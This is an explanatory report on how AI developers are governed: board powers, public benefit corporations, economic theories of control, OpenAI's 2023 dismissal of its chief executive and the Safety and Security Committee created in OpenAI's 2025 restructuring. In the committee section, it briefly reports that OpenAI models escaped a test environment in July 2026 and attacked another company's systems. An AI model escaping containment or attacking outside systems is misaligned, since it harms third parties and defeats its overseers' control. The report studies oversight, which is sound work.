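# Governance structures of AI developers: formal controls and organisational adaptability

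## Boards, decision rights and why rules fall behind the work

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them or build them into products. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A developer's governance structure consists of the charter, board of directors, shareholder votes, contracts and internal policies that determine who makes its decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have each added something unusual to the standard structure. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces those additions to concern about AI safety.

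Such structures are meant to protect a mission, a secret or the public, in a field where the technical work changes faster than companies usually rewrite their rules. Four matters need governing:

- The board: who elects the directors, who can dismiss them, and who can change those arrangements.
- Decisions to train and release models. A recognised power to make, block or reverse such a decision is a decision right. It matters for internal deployment too, meaning the use of a model inside the company before or without a public release.
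- Access to model weights and methods. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run it. The methods are often trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.
- The safety process, which developers commonly set down in a safety framework. This is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level of each triggers safeguards (a capability threshold) and what the company must then do.

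### Shareholders, directors and managers

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as are two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, with or without cause. They also vote on changes to the charter and on some large transactions, but they do not set budgets or approve products. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day. The board may delegate much of its power to a committee of directors, and Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have such a committee for safety.

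Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms in ordinary start-ups buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and insist on board seats to reduce their risk. The firms can then influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it sells itself.

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, meaning that the law obliges them to look after someone else's interests. In Delaware they owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024) stresses that the duty of care requires an informed decision, not necessarily a correct one. Courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, which the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes as the business judgment rule. Directors may also rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them. A board that approves a model based on a safety report that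 looks competent has therefore probably met its duty, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

The duty to shareholders can still leave a board no choice. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached that duty, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

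### Public benefit corporations and share classes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors have more room to weigh other interests against shareholders' returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The subchapter does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and if some person of sound judgment could have approved their decision.

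Directors owe no duty to the public that the company promises to benefit, so a member of the public cannot sue them for failing to strike the balance. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares between them can sue. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, put OpenAI's value at over $500 billion in early 2026, which makes 2% worth more than $10 billion. For a company on a national stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. A public listing therefore lets many more investors sue, but investors have little reason to complain when the board errs in favour of profit.

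Disclosure does not fill the gap, because the Delaware Code requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, against standards that the board itself picks. A charter may demand more. Ebrahim instead describes an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public. Experience is also limited, because publicly traded PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

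Besides adopting the PBC form, which changes what directors may consider, a company can use share classes to change who chooses the directors. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows classes with full, limited or no votes. Laster, a Delaware judge, described a simple version in a case about Bumble, in which each share had one vote, or ten if it belonged to the founder or to the investment firm Blackstone. A charter can also let one class elect certain directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its board through such a class.

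OpenAI's nonprofit holds 26% of the business's stock but, Ebrahim reports, appoints every member of the business's board. Ebrahim also wrote that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the business, but this treats its share of the stock as a measure of control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which compares AI developers on safety, describes the nonprofit as still in control. Whether the nonprofit uses its power over the board is a separate question.

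### What the rules leave open

Suppose a developer's policy requires certain tests before any public release. Engineers then want to use an unreleased model to work on the company's own code, a case the policy's drafters never considered. Someone has to decide whether the tests apply.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm around gaps in contracts. They distinguish specific rights, which the parties write into the contract, from residual rights of control, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the printing press decides whether it goes ahead.

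Contracts stay incomplete because it would be too expensive to specify in advance what should happen in every situation. Once a situation has arisen, the few points that matter become clear and the parties can bargain over them. In the model, this bargaining costs nothing and always produces an efficient decision. The harm from badly placed ownership therefore comes earlier, when a party who expects the other to take most of the gains invests less in the relationship. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), restates the lesson as a problem of allocating residual rights, which should sometimes all go to one owner and sometimes be split among several.

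The theory concerns firms and their assets, and it applies to a safety policy with two differences. A developer that writes its own policy usually also decides what the policy left open. The public bears much of the risk but takes no part in the bargaining, so an outcome that suits managers and investors need not be efficient for everyone else. Grossman and Hart also point out that an owner cannot bind itself to intervene only in selected cases, because residual powers are by definition the ones nobody could list beforehand. This result carries over directly, so a board with the power to stop a release "for safety" will find it hard to assure investors that it will never use the power for anything else.

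### Formal and real authority

The right to decide is of limited use to someone who does not understand the choice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an overseer, such as a board, has formal authority over which project to pursue, and a manager investigates the options and proposes one. The overseer learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the manager with probability *e*.

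If the overseer knows the options, the overseer chooses. If only the manager knows them, the manager proposes a favourite and the overseer approves it, because choosing blind would probably be worse. If neither knows them, nothing goes ahead. The manager therefore has real authority with probability *e*(1 − *E*), where *e* is the probability that the manager knows the options and *E* is the probability that the overseer does.

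If a manager is informed with probability *e* = 0.9 and a part-time board with probability *E* = 0.2, the manager has real authority with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If better information raises *E* to 0.6, this probability halves to 0.36, even though nobody's formal powers change.

That calculation holds *e* fixed, but in the model *e* changes with *E*. The manager works at becoming informed until (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), where *b* is the private benefit of getting the favoured project and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. A manager who expects to lose the decision therefore makes less effort. For illustration, if the total cost of effort rises with the square of *e*, a simpler curve than the one in the paper, effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, and *e* drops from 0.9 to 0.45.

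| | *E* | *e* | Overseer decides | Manager decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed overseer | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Better informed, manager's effort unchanged | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Better informed, manager's effort falls | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The last row shows that, in this framework, more oversight brings more control but also more occasions when nobody has found anything worth doing. That is a serious drawback for a company in a race, though it may be tolerable for a safety board.

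The numbers depend on strong assumptions. There is one overseer and one manager, and the projects look identical until someone investigates. Each side learns everything or nothing, independently of the other. The manager does not respond to bonuses, and nobody can specify the right project in a contract beforehand. An uninformed overseer is also assumed to do no worse by approving the proposal than by refusing it, which is the assumption that fits AI worst. It is reasonable for a new product line but much less so for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would do real damage, and the manager can prove which, an uninformed overseer can still withhold approval until the manager has ruled that project out. A rule that no AI model ships without specified test results works on the same principle and gives an uninformed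 board some real power.

Several extensions of the model are also relevant to AI companies. An overseer with too many matters to watch, or too little time before a decision is due, approves more without checking. Managers whose interests differ enough from the overseer's benefit from withholding what they know, so *E* depends partly on the manager. Some overseers let work start without permission but keep a right to stop it. Because stopping is costly, they use that right only when the stakes are high. A board that could withdraw an AI model its customers already depend on is in roughly this position.

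Real authority depends on who can be replaced as well as on who has information. The model does not account for employees who threaten to leave together. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees did so in 2023 after its board dismissed the chief executive, who was back within days. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that pressure from such groups may threaten private AI companies' missions more than traditional shareholders do.

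### Rules that help and rules that compel

Test requirements and sign-offs have a reputation for slowing work down, but research on written procedures is divided. Some studies link such procedures to stress and absence, others to clearer roles and more satisfied staff. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) argue that earlier researchers measured how many rules a workplace had but neglected what kind they were. They distinguish enabling rules, which help people master their tasks, from coercive rules, which extract effort and compliance from people whom management does not trust.

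Adler and Borys look for four features in an enabling rule: people can repair a problem themselves, and the breakdown prompts a revision of the rule; they can see the reasons behind the rule; they can see how their own task fits into the whole; and the rule leaves room for justified exceptions. In one company they studied, engineers under time pressure were secretly skipping steps in the procedure for changing a design. A task force found that some steps were safe to skip, and it wrote four versions of the procedure with guidance on which to use. The engineers no longer had to hide their shortcuts, and the company had a rule that described what people did.

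Coercive rules are also harder to change, because the people who follow them have neither the knowledge nor the incentive to help revise them, and everyone sees a revision as part of a power struggle. American car plants avoided changing the speed of the assembly line because each change meant negotiating again with every worker. Toyota's plants in Japan changed it monthly and took the opportunity to revise their work methods.

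This evidence comes mostly from case studies, and it concerns how employees feel about rules, not whether the rules protect outsiders. Adler and Borys also hold that enabling rules need shared goals, and that managers can use a helpful system to coerce employees. Adler's later *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* (2012) adds that employees may experience the same rules as both enabling and coercive. These ideas fit AI developers unevenly. A testing procedure can be enabling, but a rule that stops a profitable release has to compel somebody, because it exists for cases where goals diverge. Need-to-know access protects model weights by limiting employees to the information their jobs require, which removes the view of the whole that Adler and Borys value.

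### Adaptability and easy amendment

Adaptability is how quickly and how well an organisation can change a decision or a rule. A company that replaces an outdated test within a week has adapted well only if the new test is better.

Some governance documents are much harder to amend than others. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* normally requires the board to propose a charter change and a majority of the voting stock to approve it. A class of shares gets its own vote if the change would harm its rights, and if the charter requires a larger majority for some action, only that larger majority can remove the requirement. An internal safety policy has none of these protections unless the company adds them, so management may be able to rewrite it quickly.

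Amending a threshold is useful when the threshold refers to a test that every new model passes. It is dangerous when the threshold is sound and a model has just crossed it, because the pressure to amend a rule is greatest when following it is most burdensome. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning also applies to amendments. If managers understand the proposed change and the board does not, the board's approval adds little.

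Even the more binding documents can be changed. AALS (2021), from the association of American law schools, lists a two-thirds vote that Delaware's section 363 required for some public benefit corporation (PBC) amendments and mergers. The current section has no such requirement, so an ordinary majority can drop a company's public purpose unless its charter requires a larger one. Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement with the company if its structure hurt a share sale. A company can also change which state's corporate law governs it. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas and used that state's corporate law to change its own rules, and some investors have urged OpenAI and Anthropic not to do the same.

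## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Their formal authority to dismiss him was never in serious doubt, so the case shows that a board can have the authority to make a decision and still be unable to sustain it when staff and investors oppose it.

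### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees a stake but capped what either could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

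The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, not to investors. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to the press article *Non-profit motives*, this mattered to Microsoft because its licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

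Microsoft owned 49% of an OpenAI subsidiary whose operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, and its investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, but The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes that it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes a 2022 email in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that paying so much for so little control made "no sense" and asked for a new agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how.

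### 17 to 21 November

Departures had reduced the board from eight members in 2019 to six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman did not take part in the meeting.

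In an announcement published that day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of the director of research.

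By Saturday, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite, pressure from investors and employees had made the board want Altman and Brockman back. That weekend the directors also considered a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the talks in a 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it. He did not know which side had proposed it, and said that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors received nothing.

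On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had pressed for Altman's reinstatement during her two days in the post, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever now said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he also threatened to quit.

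Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

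### What the directors lacked

The directors relied on Altman for information even as they were judging him. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. They asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

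The memo gave the board more material but did little to make it more certain. In his deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in it had come from Murati, and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the other people it named. One allegation concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

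The board prepared in secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. According to Brockman, Murati was the only member of management who knew of the dismissal in advance, so the directors could not test how others would react. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

The board also had no successor who would carry on without Altman. Murati had supplied evidence against him but did not necessarily want to replace him. Shear, an outsider, took over shortly before the company's staff threatened to leave.

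The directors also had no persuasive explanation ready. WIRED reports that Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to disclose. Sutskever, who still defended the decision, blamed haste, inexperience and poor legal advice.

### How staff and investors gained real authority

When the board acted, OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares that would value the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. Such a sale lets employees sell their stakes while a company is still private, and OpenAI's collapse would have prevented it. Aprill and colleagues write that the staff letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had a financial interest in the sale.

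The signatories may not have been motivated by money alone. They also complained about the board's competence and its handling of the dismissal, and nobody has established how many signed for which reason. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own equity. He testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed", according to Calcalist, which put his stake at around $7 billion in 2026.

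Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps a stake in the company, and has to find another job. OpenAI's staff could have moved together to a company that already had the money and computers for their work. Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI from falling apart and Microsoft from losing its investment. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but its offer meant that the board risked losing OpenAI's staff if it upheld the decision.

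Microsoft also had some influence over the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, vetoed at least two, and favoured or considered one who later joined, though he described all of this as making suggestions.

The staff's threat to leave worked only on directors who thought the mission required OpenAI to survive. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A board that firmly believed this could have let the staff leave. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case. The dismissal had left four directors, so the other three still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind, but they had lost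 the support of the only director who worked inside the company.

### Rival accounts of the dismissal

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had rushed the decision and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or heard Altman's side. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

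The new board then declared full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat. OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. The directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

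Toner wrote shortly after the events that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that she and her colleagues had wanted to slow its work. McCauley later testified about lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", and said that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. Both accounts fit WilmerHale's finding of lost trust, but they differ on how far that loss was a safety problem. McCauley worried that the board could not exercise meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. On that view, directors had reason enough to act once they could no longer rely on the chief executive to tell them about an unsafe product, even if they had not found one.

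Altman denied trying to deceive the board. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports his testimony that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" and that the dismissal had seemed an incredible betrayal. He said he returned because he cared about the mission and the people, and that going to Microsoft would have made his life easier.

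### Musk v. Altman

Much of this evidence became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo the for-profit structure. He also sought a payment, which Fortune (2026) put at $150 billion and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) at up to $134 billion. Although he was not suing over the dismissal, his lawyers used it to question Altman's honesty and the nonprofit's control of the business.

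Sutskever's 2025 deposition added a first-hand account of the merger talks and exposed weaknesses in his memo. It also showed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the 2026 trial, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The idea of dismissing Altman therefore long predated the other directors' rushed process.

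Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyer named her, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said he disagreed with them.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his criticism of OpenAI assumed that they could prove their version of the facts.

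On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman had deceived his board. Musk said he would appeal.

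### Was the structure or the board at fault?

People who think that nonprofit control cannot work can quote Altman himself, who said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* cites the reinstatement as evidence that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its commitments, because a powerful investor and an irreplaceable workforce had overcome the board. If so, the problem extends well beyond these directors. A nonprofit that pays its staff in shares and relies on an investor for computing power has given both groups a reason and the means to resist decisions that reduce profits.

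The other explanation is that this board used a valid power badly. WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted within their discretion and Sutskever's criticism of the process both support this explanation. Aprill and colleagues thought the directors were probably fulfilling their duties, but also concluded that Altman had gained so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

With better preparation, the directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, written down reasons they were willing to publish and found a successor committed to staying. But the employees would still have had the same financial interest, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs. Preparation was also risky, because each extra person who knew of the plan might have told Altman. Poor execution therefore explains much of why the board lost so quickly, but it might still have lost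 if it had been careful.

The board's defeat was also only partial. The staff letter demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and Altman returned without a board seat and subject to an outside review. At trial, Altman pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The board's formal powers survived the crisis, and the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

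One dismissal over a chief executive's candour cannot show that nonprofit control is unworkable in general. Employees had to take the directors' word for what Altman had done. They might respond differently if the board blocked a model and published test results showing the model was dangerous, particularly if the company's safety researchers agreed.

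## OpenAI's nonprofit control after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the company, while the nonprofit would own part of it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan depended on the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

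OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's Attorney General that, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI made the change after prompting from both attorneys general's offices.

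When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of Delaware and California each agreed not to object to the deal in return for about 20 commitments, but neither formally approved it. Delaware's Attorney General set out the commitments in a statement, and the California Attorney General (2025) did so in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

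Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old company and the 2024 proposal. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of former OpenAI staff and advocacy groups that had campaigned against the restructuring. The main differences are:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
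| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

### The Foundation's shares

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's stock, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the old caps.

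Some critics think the nonprofit received too little in the restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* relays the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Delaware's Attorney General hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and California promised not to object on the assumption that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether they were fair because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the caps.

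The Foundation's percentage stake falls when the company sells new shares to others. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation owned 26% before that sale and bought nothing in it, its stake fell to about 22.6% (26% × 730 ÷ 840).

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. As long as it holds the Class N stock, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, however far its share of the ordinary stock falls.

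The Foundation can also dismiss the directors, but other shareholders share that power. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI Group's charter allows shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, which would be three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so hostile shareholders could not install their own candidates, but they could punish directors who put the mission first.

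Such a vote would be hard to win at present. If all shareholders voted and the Foundation used a 26% stake to oppose the removal, reaching two-thirds would take about 90% of the other shareholders' stock (66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points). If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, it would take only 74% of the other shareholders' stock.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

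- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission in its charter;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for a type called Class B;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

These are specific rights in Grossman and Hart's sense. OpenAI Group's board and managers decide everything not on the list, including budgets, products and lobbying, unless it concerns safety or security. The old nonprofit had the right to manage the whole business, but the Foundation can influence most of it only by choosing the directors.

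### The mission-only rule

In May 2025, *Not For Private Gain* warned that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter created one. The attorneys general later obtained a charter clause that creates such a duty, but only for decisions about safety and security. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, directors must make these decisions based on the mission alone, without considering shareholders' returns or any other interest.

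Suppose tests leave some doubt about whether a new model could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that doubt against the revenue from an early release, but the clause bars OpenAI Group's directors from doing so. It does not require them to delay the release, however, because the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is broad enough to support either choice. A director could argue in good faith that delay would help a less careful competitor.

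The wording of the mission has caused a separate controversy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing left out the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. But the filing only describes the mission. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation defines the mission, and OpenAI Group cannot change its own version without the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

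OpenAI Group also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

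### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation supervises safety through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which consists of Foundation directors. The SSC reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" in this area. The SSC can demand safeguards and halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

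Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). OpenAI can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. If a model passes every test but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees a danger that the tests missed, the committee can still stop the release, which gives it a residual right of control limited to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's framework, which dated from April 2025, still did not mention this right.

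The committee's power over work inside the company is less clear. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's systems, which shows that a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it.

The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must be a Foundation director and cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board. The computer scientist Zico Kolter has held the post since before the restructuring. He may observe all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, and he must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. He therefore has the same information as the board, which itself depends on what managers tell it. The other SSC members may sit on both boards, so OpenAI Group directors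 could outvote him on the committee.

### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens Class N stock in another way;
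- a move of either headquarters out of California.

A notice that lacks required information does not count. The Attorney General may hire experts to study the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

These provisions do not give the Attorney General a veto, but they do allow time to negotiate or go to court. This matters because members of the public cannot sue OpenAI Group for neglecting its mission. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial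 reasons.

Both states depend on OpenAI for information. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and some Foundation directors twice a year. In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and obstructed the state's inquiry into the July incident and others like it. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted documents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the right to regular meetings did not get the state the information it needed.

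### How the committee has used its power

Most of what is publicly known about the SSC's decisions comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

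The quoted testimony does not specify which models were delayed, why, or for how long. Some of the delays may predate the restructuring, because the SSC's powers date from September 2024.

The informal delays suggest that the committee withholds approval until managers produce evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who knows less than the manager can keep some real authority this way. It is less clear why managers have not pushed back. They may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they did not mind. There is no publicly known case in which the committee stopped a model that managers were determined to release.

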